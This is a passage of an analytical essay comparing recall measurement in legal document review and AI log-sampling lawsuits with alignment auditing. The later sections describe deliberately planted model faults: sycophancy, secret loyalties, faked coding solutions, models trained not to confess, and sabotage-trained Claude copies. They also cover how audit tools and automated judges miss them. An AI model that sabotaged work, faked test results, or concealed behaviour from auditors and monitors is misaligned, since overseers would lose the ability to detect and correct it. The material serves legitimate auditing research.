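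The suggestion makes particular sense for continuous active learning, where the first few examples matter less. Every document a reviewer labels becomes a training document, so a request for the training set is a request for everything the reviewers read. A random sample of the documents they rejected, like the 300 Uber had to give the Federal Trade Commission in 2026, would show most of the same mistakes at far less cost.

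Guha and colleagues defend a similar position, which they call "algorithmic transparency". They think disclosure of the process has probably gone as far as any reasonable weighing of costs and benefits would justify, and that better measurements should replace it. Besides recall for each cluster of documents, they want a measure of how well the sampling covered the clusters. This could reveal that a search left out a particular mailing list.

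They want results to replace most disclosure of the process, but their proposals keep more of the process in view than the slogan suggests. They want parties to disclose the software's vocabulary and how it prepares text, because the Broiler Chicken order requires such details for keyword searches but not for TAR. Where this would cost too much, an independent auditor sworn to secrecy could examine the software and the data, a judge could review the process in private, or the parties could promise in good faith to use robust methods.

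A recall figure can't do this alone, because it depends on the labels. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 documents that a neutral lawyer would call responsive, but the company's reviewers read the request narrowly and would recognise only 6,000 of them. Their search finds 5,100 of those 6,000 and none of the others. The company reports recall of 85%, but the neutral lawyer would put it at 51%. A larger sample wouldn't reveal the narrow reading, and neither would a blind reviewer who shared it. The plaintiffs in Winfield suspected a similar problem. They could have confirmed it from the rejected documents, or perhaps from the reviewers' instructions, but not from any statistic based on the City's labels.

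A recall figure also leaves out any losses from earlier keyword filters. To notice these losses, the other side needs to know which filters the company used, and preferably to have a sample of the documents they removed. A sample will also usually miss very small groups of documents. An expert who knew that the software ignores rare words could at least have asked whether it recognised "JVT" in the Qualcomm emails.

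A party can disclose its process early, whereas results come near the end, when there may be no time left to act on them. Bays and Hazam argue that early disclosure of the process lets a court settle a dispute before anyone has spent much money. However, many early disputes concern faults that turn out not to matter, which is partly why Peck put off the plaintiffs' objections in Da Silva Moore.

Disclosing the process is far less useful than disclosing the results. The plaintiffs in Da Silva Moore were entitled to read every non-privileged training email, but nobody can work out from several thousand labelled emails how many relevant ones the software will miss among three million. The plaintiffs needed the final sample to estimate that number.

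On balance, results can replace the training documents if they include the sampled documents, both accepted and rejected, and if the company explains how it filtered the collection. The table of results in Broiler Chicken comes close, but the other side never sees the rejected documents. The judge in the Insulin Pricing case postponed even the question of identifying the piles.

If privacy rules out showing those documents to an opponent, an independent auditor could relabel them instead. The opponent would then have to trust the auditor, so the producing party shouldn't choose the auditor alone. This arrangement may suit AI labs better than full disclosure, since the transcripts an audit tool searches can contain users' private conversations.

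### When the reader is a regulator

Companies that plan a large merger in the United States must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If either agency has concerns, it can issue a "second request", a compulsory demand for documents and information. The companies often use TAR to answer it, and both agencies have published model terms.

Guha and colleagues describe the Justice Department's terms, set out in a 2018 model agreement on predictive coding and a 2021 model second request. Like the Broiler Chicken order, these terms call for random samples of both responsive and non-responsive documents to check recall. They also let the department read non-responsive documents, a right the Broiler Chicken order doesn't give the requesting party. The FTC's model second request of October 2021 contains similar requirements for TAR.

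The 2018 agreement also bars a company from using search terms, manual review or tools such as email threading (which groups the messages in a conversation) to select documents for collection or remove them before TAR begins. An earlier keyword stage therefore can't inflate the recall estimate, as it could in Broiler Chicken. According to Guha and colleagues' notes on such protocols, the agreement also bars companies from using TAR on files without text and requires separate training for documents in foreign languages. Both rules make sense, because software trained on English emails may do badly on a German memo and can't read a photograph.

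The agencies can get more than private litigants mainly because they can delay the merger. A second request extends the wait before the companies can merge, and the wait doesn't end until they have complied, so they have good reason to accept the agency's terms instead of spending months contesting them. A defendant in a product-liability case usually has no such reason to hurry.

Agreement also avoids the legal problem in Biomet, where Judge Miller could find no rule that let him order disclosure, because a company can agree to show documents that no judge could make it hand over. The fullest disclosures in litigation, in Da Silva Moore and Rio Tinto, rested largely on agreement too.

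The agencies also have the advantage of issuing these requests repeatedly. Guha and colleagues suggest asking a company to compare its proposed settings with those it used before, since an unexplained change may be a sign of gaming. An agency that has handled many mergers is much better placed to notice such a change than a plaintiff with a single lawsuit.

Merger review also provides some evidence against the claim that disclosure drives companies away from TAR. A 2017 paper from the Justice Department's antitrust division, which Guha and colleagues quote, said TAR was "working effectively for both the Division and the producing party" in most investigations. The department had an interest in saying so, and companies facing a second request may have so many documents that they have little choice but to use TAR. Still, the right to read non-responsive documents doesn't seem to have made TAR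 unworkable there.

Government agencies are less successful when they have to ask a judge. In a 2014 tax case that Peck discusses, the Internal Revenue Service opposed a taxpayer's use of TAR because it feared an incomplete response. The Tax Court allowed TAR and told the agency to come back if it had grounds to believe documents were missing. The FTC did somewhat better against Uber, but it still needed a court order to see a sample of rejected documents.

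## Sampling chat logs in the lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic

Plaintiffs have won far larger samples from AI companies than the FTC's 300 documents. Judges have ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic to give music publishers five million exchanges with its chatbot, Claude. Because these records show what a model did with real users, the two disputes are closer than the earlier cases to an AI auditor's problem of finding out how often a model does something it shouldn't.

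### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. A dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The main issue is whether training a model on copyrighted work is "fair use", which American law allows without permission. ChatGPT's conversations matter because a product that repeats articles to its users might replace the originals.

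A magistrate judge had already ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs, including those users had deleted, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation*. Faced with tens of billions of conversations, OpenAI itself proposed a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) suggests the company expected to control what the sample would reveal. OpenAI offered to search the 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work.

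Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in an *Order* of 7 November 2025, told OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. She thought full production was appropriate whether or not OpenAI had already promised it, which the two sides disputed. OpenAI had based its sampling method on a ruling in the Anthropic case. Wang noted that the judge there had later made Anthropic hand over its entire sample, and that OpenAI hadn't explained why the same shouldn't apply to it. She set a deadline of 14 November, or seven days after OpenAI finished removing identifying details, which had already taken two and a half months.

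Wang refused to reconsider on 2 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Because that standard is lenient, his ruling means that Wang was entitled to order full production, but it doesn't require other judges to do the same.

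OpenAI's offer would have shown the publishers only the conversations its search found. If ChatGPT had closely reworded an article, for instance, a search for exact wording might have missed it. With the whole sample, the publishers can run their own searches and then read some of the conversations that don't match, which amounts to an elusion test. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang also reasoned that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' work could still bear on fair use, presumably because they show how people ordinarily use ChatGPT.

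Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody asked or notified users, and doubts that anonymisation will keep the chats private. The doubt is reasonable, since someone who describes a rare illness and a small employer may be recognisable without a name. To protect users, the court relied on the removal of identifying details, the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, and a protective order that governs how the parties use the material. The sample includes fewer than one conversation in 500, but anyone who is in it and still recognisable is protected only by the order.

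### What 24 matches in 20 million can show

In its defence, OpenAI told the court in a brief of 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the sample of 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026).

The observed rate is 1.2 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. The sample is large enough to easily rule out a rate of one in 10,000. But the same rate implies about 12,000 reproductions in every ten billion conversations. OpenAI can therefore truthfully call the behaviour very rare, even though it has probably happened many thousands of times, as the publishers can point out.

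The count also depends on the definition of reproduction. In the same litigation, Microsoft produced 8.2 million conversations from its chatbot, Copilot. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 59,545 of them, or about one in 140, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content. By a stricter measure, Microsoft counted only 24, which happens to match OpenAI's figure. The larger count is nearly 2,500 times the smaller one, so the choice of definition matters far more here than sampling error. Neither definition is obviously right, because 16 shared words could be a short quotation and a strict measure could miss substantial copying.

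The search may also have missed some cases. Removing identifying details might hide matches if it deleted people's names from news passages.

A sample also cannot cover logs that no longer exist. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT conversations. They also alleged that OpenAI had concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If the deleted conversations were typical of the rest, the estimate would barely change. If they contained more copying, an estimate from 20 million surviving conversations would be very precise but too low. Stein was still considering whether to decide the fair use question without a trial when he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November.

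### One million Claude records or 24.5 million

The music publishers sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023, alleging that Claude copied the lyrics of about 500 songs. The records in dispute are hundreds of millions of prompts, each with Claude's reply, from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024.

In *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (25 March 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic to search the dataset for distinctive song titles within 20 words of "lyrics". Anthropic had wanted a limit of five words, and the publishers no limit. She also ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample to show how people typically used Claude, which keyword searches couldn't do at reasonable cost. She barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample didn't represent the full six months.

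The parties then disagreed about the sample size. In their *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), Concord Music Group and Anthropic both assumed for the calculation that 0.006% of records, or six in every 100,000, were relevant. Anthropic proposed a sample of one million, and the publishers wanted 24.5 million.

Anthropic's data scientist explained the calculation in Chen (2025), *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*. It uses a relative margin of error, meaning a percentage of the rate itself. A 25% margin on 0.006% gives a range of 0.0045% to 0.0075%. If p is the expected rate and E is the relative margin, the sample size for 95% confidence is:

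n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × E²)

With p = 0.00006 and E = 0.25, this comes to 1,024,365 records. (For the publishers' 5% margin it gives 25.6 million. Their slightly lower figure may reflect a correction for the finite size of the dataset.)

| Sample size | Relevant records expected | Relative margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic) | 60 | 25% |
| 5 million (ordered) | 300 | 11.3% |
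| 24.5 million (publishers) | 1,470 | 5% |

As with recall estimates, the margin of error depends almost entirely on how many relevant records the sample contains. Cutting the margin to a fifth takes about 25 times as many records.

Anthropic pointed out that the publishers had accused it of "massive" infringement but were now treating requests for lyrics as rare events. This objection was fair, because if such requests were common, one million records would be more than enough. The publishers replied, also correctly, that a single rate was not enough because the case involved many kinds of prompts and outputs, some much rarer than others. Three hundred requests for lyrics of any kind would include very few for any one of 500 songs.

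Van Keulen settled on a sample of five million in the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 23 May 2025. Both experts had accepted at the hearing that a margin of error from 10% to 25% could be valid. She also struck the paragraph in which Chen defended the 25% margin, because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format a citation and Claude had given the article a false title and false authors. She said this damaged the credibility of the whole declaration.

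The publishers had proposed taking records from fixed days before and after the complaint. Chen objected that those days might include too many weekend days or too much testing by the publishers' own investigators, and that Claude's user base was changing quickly. Van Keulen ordered random selection, with 2.5 million records from before the lawsuit and 2.5 million from after it.

Half the sample comes from before the lawsuit, which makes it easy to compare Claude before and after. That period covers only 27 of the 183 days, so an overall rate would need weighting, as in the Broiler Chicken formula.

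### Who drew the samples and who wrote the prompts

In both cases the company drew the sample from its own systems. The judges decided how much to produce and refused to let the company filter it by topic, but neither order provided for an outsider to observe the sampling. Van Keulen's ban on disputing the sample stops Anthropic from rejecting an unfavourable result, but doesn't protect the publishers from a sample skewed in Anthropic's favour. The publishers could partly check for this by comparing the number of sampled records from each day or type of account with Anthropic's usage totals.

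Van Keulen let Anthropic replace its users' names and email addresses with anonymous labels, provided each label stayed attached to that user's prompts and Anthropic kept a key. The labels hide users' names but still show whether 100 requests for lyrics came from 100 people or one. Anthropic could also mark all the conversations "Confidential". Law360 reported that in August 2025 the publishers failed to get the names of people who had used Claude to obtain lyrics.

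Anthropic had to identify its own employees and any accounts it knew belonged to the publishers, because test prompts can distort the rate of relevant records. At a rate of 0.006%, 100 million records would contain about 6,000 relevant ones. The publishers had by then disclosed 4,659 test exchanges from their own investigation. If most of those fell within the same six months, they could be a noticeable share of all the requests for lyrics.

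Anthropic also wanted to know how often the publishers' tests had failed. Without the failures, it couldn't tell whether ten successful prompts came from 12 attempts or 1,000. Van Keulen at first refused, treating the undisclosed tests as lawyers' work product. In November 2025 she ordered the publishers to say how many of their prompts were in a set of 15,000 exchanges, how many had produced lyrics and how many had encountered Claude's safeguards, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) reports that in December she ordered them to hand over every prompt and output from the investigation they ran after suing, including the failures. She also let Anthropic learn how many of the publishers' prompts were in the five-million sample.

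The publishers' tests can still reveal behavior that a random sample would miss. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says Claude gave exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs in the case when investigators asked for them directly. The publishers argue that copying for an investigator is itself infringement, so they needn't prove that it happens often. Anthropic replied that many of the flagged outputs came from the publishers' own agents, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Both points can be true, since tests show what a model can do and a random sample shows how often it does so in ordinary use. A safety auditor needs to know both, because a model might disable its own logging when asked, and a random sample wouldn't show this if no user had asked yet.

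Eumi Lee, the judge who will decide the case, complained at a hearing on 30 October 2026 that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Without agreed categories, the parties can't agree on a rate, however large the sample.

Later logs may also become evidence. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) describes a July order requiring Anthropic to keep 500 million randomly selected records, half from before 28 January and half from then until 24 March. Anthropic must also keep any records from the period that contain certain search terms. This combination is sensible because the random records can show how common something is, and the search terms should catch cases too rare for even a large sample.

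### Arguments for withholding evidence

The plaintiffs in both cases could afford statisticians and years of argument. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) covers a wider range of disputes over AI and other automated systems, and finds companies and governments using the same few arguments to withhold evidence.

Some arguments against granting access dispute the need for it. The party with the system says that a general description of its method is enough, that the developer's own tests have already shown that the system works, or that a person made the final decision. Other arguments apply however great the need is, including those about trade secrets, users' privacy, cost, and which logs the company had to keep. Cen and colleagues describe the result as a "Catch-22", in which a claimant must show what is wrong with a system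 before getting the access needed to find out.

One example is TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence in criminal cases. Defendants sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one of those refusals, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California court relied on published studies and expert testimony, most of which came from the program's developer.

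A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. The developer had written six of the seven validation studies before the court and had been involved in the other. The defence escaped the Catch-22 only because it could point to a similar program, FST, whose source code a federal judge had ordered disclosed in someone else's case in 2016. An audit of that code had found that FST ignored some of the less informative DNA data. FST's documentation didn't reveal this choice, which was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

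Cen and colleagues report that court-ordered disclosure often exposed clear flaws and led to settlements. This is good evidence that access can matter, but weaker evidence that most hidden systems are faulty, because judges are probably more willing to order disclosure when something already looks wrong, and companies also settle to avoid expense and publicity. The ChatGPT logs are a counterexample, since OpenAI resisted handing over the full sample and then used it to argue that verbatim copying is rare.

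The study also argues that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A claimant who can't inspect a model's internals might learn as much from user logs, permission to query the model, and enough computing power to do it at scale. The music publishers had similar access, using their own test prompts and a random sample of other people's. But they could test Claude because it was on sale to the public, unlike a model that a lab uses only internally.

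## AuditBench and other tests with planted behaviours

A random sample of chat logs can show how often a model has done something for its users, but an auditor who examines a model before its release has no such logs. The auditor is looking for tendencies, such as flattering people or sabotaging certain kinds of work. Recall would be the share of the model's concerning tendencies that the audit found, which nobody can calculate because nobody has a list of them.

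Sampling doesn't supply the list of a model's tendencies. A document reads the same every time and sits in a collection of known size, whereas a tendency shows only under some prompts, and there is no fixed collection of prompts to sample. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the user mentions a certain employer, which happens in one prompt in 100,000. An auditor who tried 3,000 random prompts, the number of documents in a Broiler Chicken sample, would have a 3% chance of triggering the behaviour at least once. Guessing likely triggers should work better, but the searchers in Blair and Maron's study also relied on guessing, and they missed most of what they were looking for. Tendencies are also hard to count, since agreeing with a user's mistakes and praising a user's bad poem could be one tendency or two.

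Testers therefore train a model to have a particular fault, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is, and see whether the auditor finds it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. With enough planted faults, the share found is an estimate of recall. A public set of model organisms lets anyone compare tools on the same material, much as TREC did for e-discovery. Other testers plant flaws in code for the same purpose.

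### Fifty-six models with something to find

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models of this kind in *AuditBench*. They trained each one from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, show in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another leans slightly towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that merely returns the expected test answers and presents it as a complete solution.

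The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. With both methods, every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

Many of these models would also describe their hidden behaviour when asked, which made the auditor's job too easy. In the blog post that introduced the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on 9%. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. The stronger method reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively. The benchmark has 56 models, one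 for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of further training.

The auditor is also an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It questions the target model, with or without an extra tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then submits ten predictions, and another model decides whether any describes the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits of every target model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,600 audits.

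Allowing ten predictions is generous. Usually at most one can be right, so the list would be weak evidence that a model has any particular behaviour on it. Every model in the set also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a clean model. The list of behaviours is now public, so a future agent that had memorised it could name ten of the 14 at random and score 71%, higher than any tool scored in the study.

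### What the tools found

Three of the tools give the agent unusual ways to prompt the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, it has the target write the user's side of the conversation. With text completion, it has the target continue plain text. The team also built a "scaffolded" version of each, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and the agent reads all the results.

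| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, another audit tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting tools made no difference until a helper model wrote the prompts. One reason is that the agent underused them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used that tool.

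Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse at finding the planted behaviour. Petri had already tested each target in a range of invented situations, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations. With these summaries, it recognised the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it used chat alone. But it recognised the model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Another method steered the target towards honest answers by altering its internal activity, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead.

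The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. For the model that fakes its programming solutions, one tool picked out internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong hint, the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. In e-discovery, it corresponds to the difference between the recall of one stage and end-to-end recall. It is a good reason to distrust figures for an audit tool tested without the agent or person who will use it.

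How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, but its overall average of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the rest. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that this tool finds 87% of hidden behaviours, even though it finds less than a third in the other models. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

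The published averages may make the tuned tools look a little better than they are, because they include the 12 models, covering six of the behaviours, that the team used for tuning. The scores are probably also lower than a current agent would achieve, since much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. Anyone can rerun the test with a newer agent, which is one of the main advantages of a fixed benchmark.

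### Human teams and automated auditors

AuditBench grew out of a 2025 game in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what people want. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

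That was encouraging, but only four teams took part. Even if they were a random sample of competent teams, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 19% to 99%. The game is also hard to repeat. Anthropic explains in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) that auditors can't play again once they know the answer, and there aren't enough experts to keep recruiting new ones. An AI agent can start afresh any number of times, so Anthropic built three agents and tested each on planted behaviours.

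The first agent investigated the same model that the human teams had. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal activity. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which was right. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so its success rate on a new game may be lower than 42%.

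The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had already named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. This result is useful, but it doesn't measure recall, because the agent didn't have to discover the behaviours itself.

The third agent looked for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations at once, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours (95% interval 35% to 93%). It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. A commenter on Anthropic's post on the forum LessWrong wrote that the agents had found self-promotion and emotional bonding but missed faked test results and deliberately poor research, which are much more dangerous. Three misses are too few to establish a pattern, but a tendency to find mild cases and miss grave ones would be a problem in an audit tool.

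### Petri, Bloom and their judges

Anthropic released Petri as a free tool in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an office assistant finding evidence of wrongdoing. An auditor model acts out the situation, playing the users and inventing the results of any software the model being tested tries to use. A judge model scores the conversation for traits such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the worst conversations. The first release included results for 14 models in 111 situations.

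A Petri score depends on how many of the test situations encourage the model to misbehave, and that mix is largely arbitrary, as Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges. The scores can rank two models that went through the same situations, but they don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, which would be the equivalent of prevalence in e-discovery.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring one behaviour at a time, unlike Petri, which is used for exploration. The tool generates many situations that might bring out the behaviour and reports the share of conversations in which a judge model rates the behaviour at least 7 out of 10.

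Both tools depend on the judge, and a judge that overlooks misconduct lowers recall just as a careless document reviewer does. The Bloom team checked its judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing 11 models' scores with its own. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same ordering as the human scores. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four transcripts for each.

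Rank correlation is also an odd way to check a judge that has to apply a cut-off. A judge that scored every transcript two points lower than people did would have a perfect correlation but miss every case that people rated 7 or 8. The team looked for this kind of problem and found that Opus and the human labels agreed best at the top and bottom of the scale, with no systematic error in the few large disagreements. A later user could learn more by measuring the judge's recall and precision at the cut-off, on more transcripts of the relevant behaviour.

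Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom as a whole. They instructed models to show ten behaviours, one at a time, and ran Bloom on each instructed model and on an ordinary copy. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Bloom was therefore arguably right not to separate them, and self-promotion was a bad test because the ordinary model already did it.

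The result can change with the model that runs the conversations. One planted behaviour was becoming increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. The altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six when other models did. A recall figure for Bloom or Petri therefore means little unless the models and settings used are reported with it.

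For Petri's second version, Anthropic had three models from different companies score each conversation: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. This reduces the risk that Claude will score other Anthropic models too leniently, but all three judges can still make the same mistakes, which only human labels would expose. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company would see its results as neutral. Petri's accuracy matters because Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

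### A blind audit that included clean models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a Broiler Chicken test of a real audit. The researchers trained three copies of an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They didn't train the copies to hide it. They then added two models without planted sabotage and ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

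He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two clean models. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do as well about once in 32 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Because the test included clean models, it also provides some evidence about false alarms, which the success rates in AuditBench can't provide.

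Without the researcher, the automated audit would have caught only one of the three models. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and the scores and summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged it. The researcher found this evidence by opening the highest-scoring transcripts. But the overall report left it out, and the average scores for these two models were similar to those of the clean models, which also behaved erratically at times. Epic complained about the same effect in its case against Apple.

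The test was easy in some ways. The saboteurs weren't hiding anything, and they sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the audit more chances to detect them. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their audit would catch a model that sabotages openly. Even catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%.

Human review also helps only if the reviewer looks at the evidence. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, with and without AI help. The help raised their success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted, with little change, the AI's verdict on whether a reply was harmful. If Anthropic's researcher had accepted the automated report in this way, he would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

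### How much 14 behaviours can show

Suppose a tool finds 12 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. Its estimated recall is 86%, and the standard binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 98%. The tool might therefore miss as few as 2% of behaviours or as many as 43%.

The 56 models aren't 56 independent tests, because each behaviour appears in four of them. If the agent never asks about Russia, it will probably miss the secret loyalty in all four. Counting models instead of behaviours therefore makes the interval too narrow. Finding the behaviour in 48 of the 56 models also gives 86%, but with an interval of 74% to 94%.

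Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent tests the results are worth. If ρ is the correlation between results on models that share a behaviour, the 56 models are worth:

56 ÷ (1 + 3ρ)

The effective sample size is the full 56 if results for the four models are uncorrelated, about 22 if the correlation is 0.5, and 14 if the models always succeed or fail together. Running each audit 16 times doesn't help much either, because it gives a precise success rate for these 14 behaviours but little information about a fifteenth. Similarly, a law firm that read the same 14 documents 64 times would learn little about the rest of the collection.

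The rule Lewis and colleagues proposed for document review shows how many behaviours a convincing test would need. Finding all 14 planted behaviours would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a tool's recall is above 80%. To show recall above 90%, the tool would have to find 29 out of 29, and to show recall above 95%, 59 out of 59. These figures assume that the behaviours are a random sample of the ones we care about, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater.

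Comparing two tools is easier than measuring how well either one performs, because both are tested on the same behaviours and an unusually hard behaviour lowers both scores. The finding that scaffolding helps is therefore more reliable than the 58% figure.

### From planted faults to natural ones

A natural fault develops during a model's ordinary training, while testers plant one with a short burst of training on a single subject. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) discusses an earlier finding by Minder and colleagues that such narrow training can leave readable traces inside a model. An audit tool may then succeed by finding the traces rather than the fault.

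Something like this probably happened in AuditBench. The model that favours Anthropic's researchers was very hard to catch by ordinary questioning, but scaffolded user sampling, in which the agent has the model write messages as a user, exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, because the training conversations were full of such people. This clue might be missing from a model that had picked up the same favouritism in another way.

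Planting can also damage a model and make its fault harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. These models scored 86% of the original model's level on a conversation test and 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining them by a different method recovered much of the loss. In a separate group of 19 models, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Because planting can make the recall figure too high or too low, subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

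Sheshadri and colleagues also found an accidental side effect in their first set of models, some of which would finish a reply and then write the user's next message. This appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against confession. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, which they fixed before retraining the affected models and repeating the experiments.

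One response to these problems is to plant more carefully. Wang and colleagues suggest blending the altered model with the original by averaging their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

A value of q near 1 keeps the planted behaviour strong, while lowering it makes the model more natural but weakens the behaviour. The tester has to find a value at which the model still misbehaves reliably but otherwise acts like the original. Another response, used in AuditBench, is to plant each behaviour in several ways and report the results separately, so that a tool that works only on document-trained models isn't credited with success on the others. This seems the more useful response for now, because nobody knows which kind of planting most resembles a natural fault.

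The second objection is that testers plant only what they can imagine. All 14 behaviours in AuditBench came from a list somebody wrote, and an agent built by similar people may well look for the same behaviours. A high score could then mostly mean that the testers and the agent's builders think alike.

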